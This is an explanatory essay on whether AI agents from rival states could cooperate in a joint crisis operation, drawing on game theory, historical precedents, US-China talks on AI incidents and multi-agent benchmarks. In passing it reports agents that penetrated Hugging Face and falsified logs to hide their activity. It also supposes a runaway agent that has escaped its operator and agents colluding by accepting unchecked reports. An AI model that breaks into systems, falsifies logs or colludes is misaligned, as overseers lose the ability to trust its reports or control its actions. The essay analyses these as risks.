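# Can AI agents built by rival states cooperate in a joint crisis operation?

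## The question and the terms it needs

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little step-by-step direction. A joint crisis operation is an emergency response in which two or more states act on a common task instead of only informing each other. If two rival governments each assigned agents to the same emergency, such as a malware outbreak, the agents might end it sooner by working together.

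There is no public case of AI agents built by rival states carrying out a joint crisis operation. The evidence on whether they could is indirect and comes from experiments with mixed groups of models, game theory, the record of human organisations in similar positions, and the first diplomatic steps on AI incidents between the United States and China. These sources differ a good deal in strength. An experiment shows how particular models behaved in a particular set-up. A theorem holds for any player, but only in situations that meet its assumptions.

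### Agents and principals

An agent differs from a chatbot mostly in that it acts. The International AI Safety Report defines agents as systems that plan, reason and use tools to accomplish real-world tasks, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. On a hospital network, those tools would be log-ins, scanners and the power to shut a machine down, all of which an attacker also wants.

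The principal is the person, organisation or government on whose behalf an agent acts. Two agents with different principals are different agents, even if they run on the same model. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, gives the example of two copies of Anthropic's Claude, one instructed to book a flight to Istanbul and the other to Copenhagen. Both might be satisfied as long as someone books a flight, or each might insist on its own city, and an outsider would struggle to tell which. The same uncertainty would apply to the agents of two governments using the same model, since each government would write its own instructions.

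Governments usually get their agents from companies. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) repeat Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison's point that private companies are driving the development of AI, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons. A state's agent may therefore have habits from its training that the state did not choose and may not know about.

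*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) separates "vertical" problems, between a principal and the agent that should serve it, from "horizontal" problems, between principals whose interests differ. Alignment, the effort to make an AI system pursue what its principal intends, addresses vertical problems. But *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) notes that agents aligned with their own principals can still come into conflict if the principals' interests diverge. In a joint crisis operation, for example, an agent aligned with its government will withhold help when that government wants it to.

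Cooperation between agents from rival states can thus fail at two levels, between the agents and between their governments, and failure at either level can undo success at the other. *You Only Align Once* (2026), a study of how cooperative behaviour spreads among agents, includes a scenario with both levels. AI advisers to two governments recommend each month whether to coordinate economic relief or put domestic stimulus first. Their instructions place them six months before a general election and describe the embarrassment of defending long-term cooperation while the rival country's leader poses at new factories. Pressure from its government's voters therefore gives an adviser a reason to refuse coordination even if it has nothing against its counterpart.

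AI agents can also cause trouble between the governments. In *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, The Straits Times quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who found it unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. In a joint crisis operation, the agents might be inside such infrastructure on purpose.

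### An invented outbreak

In a hypothetical case, malware is disabling 120 hospital networks across two rival states, A and B, and it spreads again from any network left infected. Each state supplies three agents. Each agent has 40 units of capacity, representing computing power and specialist tools, and uses one unit to clear each network.

Each agent has 40 units of capacity and uses one unit for each network it clears. Normally it clears two networks an hour for ten hours, which uses half its capacity. Six agents at this pace clear 120 networks. An agent can also clear four an hour, which uses all 40 units in ten hours. To do so, it must draw on capacity that its country wants to keep, perhaps for the next attack or for use against the other state.

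Now suppose B keeps its agents idle. At the normal pace, A's three agents clear 60 networks in ten hours, and the malware can spread again from the other 60. At the faster pace, they clear all 120 (ignoring reinfection) but have no units left. B's hospitals are then working again, and B still has all 120 of its units.

### Coordination, cooperation and collusion

Coordination means fitting actions together when the parties already want the same outcome. The standard example is driving, where left and right work equally well and drivers are in danger only if they choose differently. Hammond and colleagues tested this by training one copy of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old, on the American convention of pulling right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian convention of pulling left. Given the same street scenes, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of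 40 simulations, while unspecialised models failed in 2 of 40. The sample is small, but it is fairly clear that the two models failed because they had the same aim but incompatible conventions, with no chance to declare them beforehand.

Cooperation is harder because it means acting for a joint benefit when each party could gain by not doing its part. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of a pandemic, in which countries do better overall if they share medical supplies and don't disrupt supply chains, but each comes under great pressure to break such an agreement and look after itself. Game theorists call this a mixed-motive game because the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

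Collusion is cooperation between agents that their principals have not authorised. The best-documented case close to this involves German petrol stations, which began to adopt adaptive pricing software widely in 2017. Hammond and colleagues cite research that found margins rose by 28% in markets with two competing stations, and by 9% across all markets with any competition. They read this as strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted towards collusion, at the expense of drivers. The case fits the definition only loosely, because the station owners were the principals and they profited. In the hospital case, six agents under time pressure might come to accept one another's reports of clean networks without checking them, which would harm the governments themselves.

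Hammond and colleagues use the same distinctions to classify what can go wrong. They call a failure between agents with the same goal miscoordination, and a failure between agents with partly different goals conflict. Conflict need not be violent; the term covers any outcome that could have been better for one party without being worse for another. They call cooperation collusion when it happens in settings where people do not want it. They expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about others. They do not expect the same of conflict and collusion, where more capable agents may produce worse outcomes. Better models might well solve the ambulance problem without solving the medical-supplies problem.

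### The prisoner's dilemma and its neighbours

The usual model of the harder problem is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or to defect (not do their part), without knowing the other's choice. The numbers below show how much each player values each outcome, with player A's payoff first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

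If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A gets more by defecting in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone.

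The outbreak fits this table only if the governments have certain preferences. Cooperating here means sending the three agents to work on all 120 networks, and defecting means keeping them back. A lone cooperator ends up with clean hospitals, an empty reserve and a rival at full strength. That outcome is worth 0 in the table and mutual defection is worth 1, so a government must prefer a continuing outbreak on both sides to being the only one with its reserve spent. It would have to care a great deal about relative gains, meaning how much it benefits compared with its rival and not just in total. This ranking is grim, but not absurd for states that expect to fight each other.

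The game changes if the governments have different preferences, and Dafoe and colleagues show why the difference matters. If each government would rather clear every hospital alone than see the outbreak continue, they are playing Chicken, in which two drivers head straight at each other. Mutual defection is then the worst result for both, and each side holds out in the hope that the other will give way. If neither side could gain by holding back while the other worked, the game would be a Stag Hunt, in which hunters must work together to catch a stag and the only danger is that one loses confidence in the other and goes after a hare.

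In a Stag Hunt, talking can be enough, because a player who announces that it will cooperate does best by cooperating if the other believes it. In Chicken, talk may fail because each side has a reason to ignore what it hears. A player who can credibly commit to driving straight makes swerving the other's best option. Cooperation in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma needs a conditional commitment, a binding promise to cooperate if and only if the other does. Two governments could therefore misjudge what they need by misjudging which game they are in, and each may have reasons to hide its true preferences.

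Payoffs show what a player stands to gain but not what a given AI model will do, so researchers also test models in such games. They pair a model with copies of itself (self-play) or with different models (cross-play). Cross-play is the closer comparison here because rival states would most likely use different models. Good results in self-play can mislead, because copies share habits that other models lack. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) raises the possibility that agents value other agents only as a means to their own goals. How readily they coordinate could then depend largely on similarity, since similar agents are more likely to share goals and find each other easy to work with. The driving experiment suggests that even small differences can cause trouble, because both specialised models started out as GPT-3.5.

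### A ladder of joint action

The choice between cooperating and defecting is too coarse for planning an operation. States can act together to very different degrees, and each step up a ladder of joint action asks more of them than the step below. In the hospital case the ladder looks like this:

1. Warning the other side. State A tells State B that the malware exists and how it spreads. The agents never meet.
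2. Keeping out of each other's way. The governments agree where each side's agents will operate and how to recognise them, so that neither side mistakes the other's clean-up for an intrusion.
3. Working in parallel. Each state clears its own networks during the same ten hours, and the two sides report progress to each other. A network that one state neglects can now reinfect the other's.
4. Following a shared plan. The governments adopt one list of 120 networks, in one order, and divide it among the six agents. Some agents may have to work on the other state's networks.
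5. Acting as one team. The agents pool what they know, reassign work from hour to hour and draw on each other's capacity. An agent from A may find itself taking direction from an agent from B.

Warning alone is not a joint crisis operation, because the parties do not work on a common task. The United States and China have so far agreed to cooperate at the level of warning, through a channel for AI-related incidents, as ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

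Keeping out of each other's way is mostly a coordination problem, since both sides lose if their agents collide. From parallel work upwards, each side also has an incentive to leave the effort to the other, and that incentive grows with the stakes. A state that has sent its agents across the border under a shared plan has more to lose if its partner stops work than a state whose agents stayed at home, and it has let the rival see more of how its agents operate. The benefit of the higher steps is that six agents working from one list can go first to the networks spreading the malware fastest, whichever country those are in, which two separate efforts cannot do.

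### Where the question comes from

When Dafoe and colleagues wrote their 2020 agenda, the most famous results on AI systems playing against one another came from chess, Go, poker and StarCraft. Two-player games of this sort are pure conflict: one side's gain is the other's loss, so the players have no reason to cooperate. Dafoe and colleagues checked whether multi-agent research as a whole also leaned towards pure conflict. In machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers, around 10 to 15% of the citations to multi-agent work went to studies of pure conflict, against 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research. Yet pure conflict is rare among possible games. Two players with two options each can face 144 distinct games, if one counts only how they rank the outcomes, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest.

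In their agenda, Dafoe and colleagues gave the name Cooperative AI to research on helping people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. They grouped the abilities needed for this under understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. The agenda covered relations between states through the pandemic example, although they did not expect problems on that scale to be the field's immediate concern. Hammond and colleagues, in a 2025 report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, put more weight on how groups of agents fail, and treated military uses as one of the settings where conflict between agents would be most worrying.

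A 2026 position paper by Fujimoto and Benz, of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, has a short section on "Cooperative AI between Adversaries". It draws on the Cold War to argue that rivals with catastrophic capabilities need ways of cooperating to avoid destroying each other. Fujimoto and Benz call for research on collective decision-making and on simulated negotiations among several parties. They also suggest that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, could take part in international networks of experts that manage conflicting aims, an idea they describe as understudied. They focus more on arms control than on emergencies, and they report no experiments of their own. The paper gives a reason to study cooperation between rivals' agents but little evidence of how it would turn out.

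Much of the existing research also assumes a designer with authority over all the agents. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* characterises work on AI cooperation as mainly "mechanism design", the study of how to build institutions or models so that desirable cooperation follows. That suits a company with a fleet of its own agents, but two rival governments have no designer above them both, and neither is likely to let the other adjust its agents. Hammond and colleagues likewise argue that when self-interested parties develop their agents independently, a remedy is unlikely to help if it requires every agent to use the same learning algorithm or requires someone to modify the agents' objectives.

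## Agreeing on the emergency and on who decides

Two rival governments have no authority above them, so they have to agree on whether an emergency calls for a joint response and who may direct the agents in it. Rival states have reached such agreements several times for operations with human crews and older machines.

### Four tests for a suitable emergency

An emergency is suited to cooperation between rivals when both lose if nobody contains it, neither gains much from the other's loss, the task divides into parts that each can do alone, and both can see whether the work has succeeded. The first two conditions reduce what a government can gain by holding back. This moves the situation away from the prisoner's dilemma and towards the Stag Hunt, where the main obstacle is each side's doubt that the other will cooperate. The last two reduce how much the rivals must trust each other, because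 each side can keep control of its own equipment and check the result for itself.

Some invented numbers show how much depends on the second test. Suppose that state A could spend one unit of capacity on clearing a hospital network in state B, and that B will not clear it otherwise. Let *r* be the number of A's own networks that this saves from reinfection, on average. Let *c* be the value A puts on the unit of capacity, and *w* the harm A sees in its rival recovering one network, both measured in networks of its own. A gains by helping only if

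*r* > *w* + *c*

If *r* is 0.5, *c* is 0.2 and *w* is 0.1, helping is worthwhile, because 0.5 is more than *c* + *w*, which is 0.3. If relations worsen and *w* rises to 0.4, *c* + *w* becomes 0.6 and A does better to keep its unit, even though the malware is as dangerous as before.

The four tests give quite different results for four kinds of emergency.

| Emergency | Both lose if it continues | Little gain from the rival's loss | Task divides | Both can see success |
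|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital outbreak | Yes, through reinfection | Yes, unless one suspects the other | Yes, by network | Partly |
| Earthquake in one state | No | Usually | Yes, by area | Yes |
| Runaway AI agent | Yes, if it crosses borders | Doubtful | Partly | Hardly |
| Naval standoff | Yes, if shooting starts | No | No | Partly |

The hospital outbreak does well on these tests as long as neither government believes the other wrote the malware. The United States and China would struggle to meet that condition. Defense One's *US military needs to talk to China on space, cyber issues* (2024) mentions American sanctions on a Chinese cyber firm over a "potentially deadly" ransomware attack, and a Chinese accusation that a US intelligence agency stole trade secrets from technology companies. The fourth test is also difficult, because a network can look clean from outside while the malware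 lies dormant.

An earthquake in one country fails the first test, because the other loses little by staying away. Help is then more a gift than a bargain, though rivals do sometimes give it. Greece and Turkey sent rescue teams to each other after their earthquakes of August and September 1999. Because the helping country has little at stake, earthquake relief would be a good place to try out agents from both sides on tasks such as dividing up a search area. Success there would reveal little about how either government behaves when its own security is at risk.

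A runaway AI agent, one that has escaped its operator's control and is breaking into systems, threatens everyone it can reach. But the state whose company built it would want to stop it without revealing how it works, and the rival might prefer to capture a copy. The two states would also find it hard to confirm that they had stopped it. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models penetrated Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. If an agent can falsify logs, a log that shows no activity is weak evidence that the agent is gone.

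The naval standoff is the least suitable of the four. Both fleets lose if someone opens fire, yet each gains if the other backs down, as in the game of Chicken. They have no common task to divide, but they can usefully agree on how close ships may come to each other and whom to call after a collision.

### Three operations that worked

The longest-lived precedent is Cospas-Sarsat, a satellite system that locates ships, aircraft and people in distress. Agencies of the Soviet Union, the United States, Canada and France agreed to build it in November 1979, about a month before Soviet troops entered Afghanistan. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in June 1982. That September it picked up the signal of a light aircraft that had crashed in British Columbia, and rescuers reached three survivors.

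The Soviet Union put receivers on its own navigation satellites, and the United States carried Canadian and French instruments on its weather satellites. Each country ran its own ground stations, but all four used the same radio signal and message format. A beacon sends a burst of about half a second roughly every 50 seconds, with a code that identifies the beacon. A satellite relays the burst to a ground station, which works out the beacon's position from the change in frequency as the satellite moves overhead. A national control centre then forwards the alert to the rescue service responsible for the area. Soviet and American engineers never needed access to each other's satellites. The four countries turned the arrangement into a treaty in 1988, with a first term of fifteen years and automatic extensions.

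The Center for Year 2000 Strategic Stability lasted a few weeks. American and Russian officials feared that computers misreading the date on 1 January 2000 might produce a false warning of a missile attack. Russia broke off cooperation on the problem in the spring of 1999 over NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, but the two defence ministers signed an agreement that September. From late December to mid-January, about twenty Russian officers sat beside American ones at Peterson Air Force Base in Colorado.

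The United States controlled nearly everything at the centre, including the building, the sensors and the screens. The Russian officers saw processed data on missile launches but had no access to the warning systems that supplied it. They therefore had to trust an American feed, though they could telephone Moscow to compare it with data from Russia's own radars and satellites.

Off Somalia, a larger group of rivals worked against pirates. China sent its first escort ships to the Gulf of Aden in December 2008, and Russia, India and Japan also sent ships under national command, alongside forces led by the European Union, NATO and the United States. Their officers met at regular conferences in Bahrain, called Shared Awareness and Deconfliction, and exchanged sightings over an unclassified internet chat system. Merchant ships followed an agreed corridor. From 2012, China, India and Japan coordinated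 their convoy schedules so that a ship that missed one escort waited less for the next. The International Maritime Bureau counted 237 attacks by Somali pirates in 2011 and 15 in 2013, although armed guards on merchant ships probably account for much of the drop.

All three operations relied heavily on separate equipment and a narrow common interface, the agreed point at which two systems exchange information. The interface was a signal and a message format for Cospas-Sarsat, a screen and a telephone in Colorado, and a chat room, a corridor and some timetables in the Gulf of Aden. On the ladder of joint action, the Colorado centre stayed at the warning step. The navies worked in parallel, and their convoy timetables came close to a shared plan. Cospas-Sarsat follows a shared plan for distributing alerts. No rival took command of another's equipment in any of the three operations, so they do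 not show that rivals can reach the top step, where agents from both states act as one team.

The response to the outbreak could follow the same pattern. Each state's agents would stay inside their own country's networks and exchange short messages with fixed fields, such as the network's number, whether it is infected, the strain of malware and the time of the last scan. The response would be somewhat slower, because A's agents could not be sent to B's worst-hit hospitals, but neither state would have to let a rival's agents into its networks.

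These cases are a flattering sample. People write histories of arrangements that worked, and proposals that died in a ministry leave little trace.

### Talks that stopped

A useful arrangement between rival states can stop for reasons unrelated to its purpose. Under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, American and Chinese officers discuss how their ships and aircraft should behave near one another. According to *Trump's Return Scrambles Outlook* (Gupta, 2024), they met regularly from 1998 until China suspended military contacts after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taipei in August 2022.

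The last session before the break took place online from 14 to 16 December 2021, U.S. Indo-Pacific Command noted. The next was a two-day meeting in Honolulu in April 2024, more than two years later. Clark, in *U.S., Chinese military officials resume talks on operational safety*, described it as a resumption. By November 2024 the regular schedule had resumed, with a working group and an annual plenary session, the South China Morning Post reported.

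Talks on other subjects stopped too. Gupta describes climate discussions as stalled in the spring of 2023, although both countries stood to benefit from them. In July 2024, after the maritime talks had resumed, China ended consultations on arms control, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. A common interest therefore did not protect talks from a dispute about something else, and cutting them off was a way to show displeasure.

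When officers meet only twice a year, a suspension means they miss a meeting. If it came while agents were halfway through clearing 120 networks, it would leave some hospital networks only partly cleaned, and the government that had just withdrawn might still have working log-ins. A joint crisis operation would need to plan for a suspension from the start.

### The incident channel

Gupta reports that the United States and China held a policy dialogue on AI in 2024 and shared the position that unsupervised AI must not control critical weapon systems, above all the decision to use a nuclear weapon. In May 2026, after President Trump's state visit to China, Beijing confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI, according to the South China Morning Post (2026).

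That dialogue was first held in September, during a round of trade negotiations in the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the session, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, and their teams agreed on a channel for major AI incidents.

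Both governments published the result at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, on 25 and 26 September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House fact sheet announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and a dialogue on risks and benefits that would meet again by November. "SI" stands for super intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. China's foreign ministry listed the same two items in an eight-point consensus. It used the term "artificial intelligence" but said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

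The difference in wording may matter. If "super intelligence" is just another name for AI, the two texts cover the same incidents. But if American officials came to use the term only for the most powerful systems, the two governments could disagree about whether the channel covers an accident with an ordinary agent.

It also matters that trade officials lead the AI dialogue, inside a trade mechanism. Mint reported that the two countries' trade truce had been extended by only two months beyond its 10 November expiry. After the events of 2022, it would not be surprising if a collapse in the tariff talks also ended the AI dialogue. This is a guess based on how the talks are organized, as neither government has publicly linked the two.

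Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), they agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship, and Xi called for closer coordination against AI risks and for AI to remain under human control. Xinhua's account does not mention the incident channel. In an interview reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Xinhua reported only the broader principle of human control, so the evidence for the military commitment is Bessent's account.

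聯合新聞網 reported that the next round of the AI dialogue was confirmed for 27 November. The public texts from before that date describe a channel that the two governments had agreed to create, but contain no evidence that anyone had used it.

### The military talks

In September the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention between their militaries, though the Chinese statement was only a page long and contained little detail, ABC News reported. Defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November as the Crisis Communication and Prevention Working Group. They discussed further channels for managing crises and ways to exchange information quickly, but the American side gave no details of specific agreements, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*.

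UA.News, drawing on the South China Morning Post, called this the group's first meeting, but China's defence ministry called it the fourth in Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels*. The ministry's number is more credible, since a Pentagon release carried by Defense-Aerospace (2020) announced that the first Crisis Communications Working Group had met by video on 28 and 29 October 2020. In 2024 the Pentagon welcomed plans to convene such a group by the end of the year, and that December a Pentagon official told Defense One that discussions with the group had taken place. The confusion may have arisen because the November meeting was the first of its kind since the September announcement, as UA.News also reports.

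The maritime talks continued too. Officers met in Hawaii in May 2026 and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, where they reviewed the rules of behaviour for encounters at sea and in the air, according to Global Times (2026). These rules belong on the second step of the ladder (keeping out of each other's way), while the AI channel belongs on the first (warning).

### What the channel still lacked

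The first of four questions still open in mid-November was what would count as a reportable incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public definition. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, suggested to VOA that a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution put the threshold higher, at serious physical or economic harm, and gave the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

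Triolo's threshold would trigger an alert when an agent got into a hospital's booking system, and Chan's only when wards lost their computers. A lower threshold gives more warning but also exposes more of each side's mistakes to a rival. According to EconoTimes, Bessent has spoken of each government notifying the other about serious incidents involving its own models. On that reading, malware of unknown origin might not qualify, even if it had disabled hospitals in both countries.

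No public text said who would staff the channel. Triolo expected it to need dedicated technical staff, either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, said that an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both leaders. The channel would then need both engineers who can read logs and someone who can reach a president at any hour, and a treasury or commerce ministry may not have both.

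The duties of companies were equally unclear. Governments often learn about an AI incident from the company that built the model, so even a working channel between capitals could go unused while the company's lawyers decided what to disclose. Triolo argued that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other.

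Nothing public set out what a state should do after receiving an alert. It might do nothing, ask questions, disconnect its networks or offer help. According to EconoTimes, the researcher Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond. Without these, one country could mistake a technical accident for an attack. A warning might make that mistake more likely if the receiver took it for an excuse prepared in advance.

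### Whether warning leads to more

Supporters of the channel see warning as a first step. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that the two capitals should get used to talking before they have to. Sisson told VOA that even a modest agreement could lay a foundation for later cooperation. There is some evidence that contacts can multiply quickly. Gupta counts more than 20 dialogue frameworks between the two countries at the end of 2024, whereas in the spring of 2023 meetings of the most senior officials were almost the only active channel.

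Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship will allow. He argues that China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talk of cooperation. He still sees value in dialogue as a way to build confidence. Michael Chase, a Pentagon official, made a similar forecast about military relations in December 2024, telling Defense One to expect "very few areas of genuine cooperation". One example he gave was accounting for missing personnel and prisoners of war. His colleague Ely Ratner said that China had explicitly refused to discuss its military modernisation, and that talks on risks in space and cyberspace also fell short of what was needed.

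Neither government seems to want the channel to become the core of a larger arrangement, either. China's foreign ministry welcomed further exchanges but said the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that Trump told the Shenzhen summit the United States opposes any "globalist" regulation of AI.

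The older cases mostly favour McGuire. After the Colorado centre closed, the American and Russian presidents agreed in June 2000 to open a permanent centre in Moscow for exchanging launch data, but it never opened. The maritime talks began in 1998 and were still about safe distances in 2026. On military crisis communication, the two sides agreed in 2020 that timely contact was important. They agreed in 2023 to restore contacts, in 2025 to establish channels and in 2026 to sign a memorandum. They seem to have kept re-establishing basic contact rather than moving on to closer cooperation.

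Cospas-Sarsat is the best counterexample. It went from an experiment to a treaty and took in many more countries, but each member kept control of its own equipment. Habit seems able to help an arrangement between rivals last longer and include more countries, but there is much less evidence that it deepens their cooperation. A government that wants its agents to do more than pass on warnings should probably negotiate for that directly instead of waiting for the channel to develop into it.

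### What a mandate must contain

Such a negotiation would have to end in a mandate, the document that tells agents and officials on both sides what they may do. It needs five items, and drafting them during an outbreak would waste hours in which the malware spreads. The two governments could agree on most of the text beforehand and leave blanks for the details. For the hospital case it might look like this:

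1. **Task.** The agents remove one identified strain of malware from the 120 networks on an attached list. A network counts as clear when it passes the same scan twice, six hours apart. A broader task, such as restoring health services, would give an agent reasons to enter systems that nobody meant to open.
2. **Duration.** The clearing work lasts ten hours, which is enough for six agents at the normal pace, and the scans have a further six. The mandate then expires unless both sides renew it. Expiry by default suits rivals because neither has to accuse the other of anything in order to end the operation.
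3. **Permitted actions.** The agents may scan, isolate a machine, delete the named malware and restore files from a backup. They may not alter logs, copy patient records or enter the other state's networks. Anything missing from the list needs human approval.
4. **Named humans with authority.** Each state names one official and a deputy, with telephone numbers that someone answers at night. The operation starts only when both officials confirm that the emergency meets the agreed trigger. Each can approve exceptions for, and stop, their own state's agents, and neither commands the other's. If they disagree about an action, the agents leave it undone.
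5. **Conditions for withdrawal.** Either state may leave at any time, since no clause could hold it there. The mandate can still fix what a departing state owes: thirty minutes' notice, a current list of cleared and infected networks, and the return of any log-ins. It should also name the events that suspend work automatically, such as an agent acting outside the permitted list, and leave the technical stopping rules to an annex.

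The fifth item would probably take longest to negotiate. A government that has used suspension as a diplomatic signal will want to keep that option, while its rival will want assurance that half the agents won't be withdrawn in the seventh hour over a political dispute such as a visit to Taipei.

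## Testing whether the agents can work together

Two governments could agree on every line of a mandate and still not know whether their agents will work well together. On its own, each government can test its agents only with copies of themselves, which provides little evidence of how they will work with the other government's agents.

### Habits that only a copy understands

Researchers ran into this problem in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and rely on each other's hints to work out what they hold. The team scores up to 25 points by completing five stacks of cards, one for each colour. Agents that practise with copies of themselves can become very good at the game, partly by inventing private signals. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of an agent that hints "blue" to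 mean that its partner should play the first card from the left. A copy of the agent would understand the signal, but an unfamiliar partner would think the hint was about its blue cards.

In the hospital outbreak, the private signal might be a status code. If A's agents mark a network as clear after one clean scan and B's agents only after two, each side's reports will make sense to its own agents but mislead the other side's. The draft mandate settles that point, but nobody can list every habit that two agents have picked up in training.

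Ad hoc teamwork means working in a team that has had no chance to coordinate beforehand. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) describes it as working with previously unseen partners under shared rewards. Zero-shot coordination is stricter, because agents that trained separately must succeed at their first meeting. Agents from rival states would be in nearly the same situation, although their governments could at least agree on a message format. Both terms apply only when the agents want the same outcome, so they cover coordination but not the harder problem of cooperation between agents with different goals.

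*The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) proposed a direct test in which an agent sees ten recorded games by its new teammates and plays one game in place of one of them. The testers then clear the agent's memory and repeat the process, at least 1,000 times. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) used a simpler test, pairing agents from separate training runs. It also proposed a training method that discourages arbitrary signals.

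Agents that work better with unfamiliar partners can score lower with copies of themselves. In the three-player games reported in *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), Other-Play agents scored 23.98 with copies of themselves and 17.36 with agents from other runs of the same method. Agents trained by off-belief learning, which in its basic form uses no conventions, scored 20.52 and 20.41. A government that tested agents only with copies of themselves would choose the Other-Play agent, even though it scored three points lower than the off-belief agent with partners from other runs. Both kinds did far worse with Clone Bot, a player of a different design, with Other-Play agents scoring 12.18 and off-belief agents 13.10.

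Those agents learned a single game from scratch. Language models are trained on much of the same human writing, so they may share many conventions before they first interact.

### Language models with unfamiliar partners

There is some evidence that AI agents can work together. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on games in which the players could not communicate, including search-and-rescue scenarios. The models often coordinated at least as well as people by settling on focal points, options that stand out enough for each player to expect the other to choose them.

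Agreeing on the obvious choice helps only if the task requires everyone to make the same choice. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) reports that two copies of one model tend to converge on the same action, which helps in a Stag Hunt, where players benefit from matching, but hurts when they need different roles. If six agents all start with the worst-hit hospital, for example, five of them are duplicating work.

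Two studies have mixed different models in one team, with different results. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 language models on Hanabi. They then put one copy of xAI's Grok 3 Mini, which averaged 14.9 points when teamed with copies of itself, among copies of OpenAI's o4-mini, which averaged 11.3 on its own teams. The mixed teams scored between these two averages, so adding the stronger model helped, and scores did not collapse as they do when agents trained to play Hanabi are given new partners. Ramesh and colleagues call this result preliminary because they tested only one pairing. Both models were also American and are now old.

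Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, which used a survival game where three agents gather materials, build and fight. Some tasks reward the team only if two or three agents act at the same moment, or if one finishes what another began. All six teams that mixed different models earned less from these joint tasks than their members had averaged in teams made up of copies of themselves, by 3.3 percentage points on average. The drop is large, because most models earned less than 10% of the available reward to begin with. Five of the six mixed teams did better on the ordinary tasks, so the agents were still competent individually.

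The models' nationality does not explain the drop. A team of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Qwen 3.6, from the Chinese company Alibaba, lost 2.2 points. A team of three Google models lost the most, 6.9 points, but its loss shrank to 3.3 when the models swapped roles. The study covered only six teams, and Tessera and colleagues treat the result as initial evidence.

They also found that communication mattered more than memory or extra reasoning. A team of Gemini copies scored 17.5% on joint tasks when its members could exchange messages, and 5.3% when they couldn't. Handovers were easier for the agents than simultaneous actions, because the timing of a handover doesn't have to be as exact. An outbreak plan should therefore have one agent finish a network before another starts on its neighbour, and avoid steps that two agents must take in the same second.

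### When two agents do worse than one

Even two agents running the same model can do worse together than one agent working alone. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 programming tasks in which two agents each add a feature to the same software. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code and could message its partner at any time, but could not see the partner's files. Pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded in about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent given both features. In a trial on 46 of the tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

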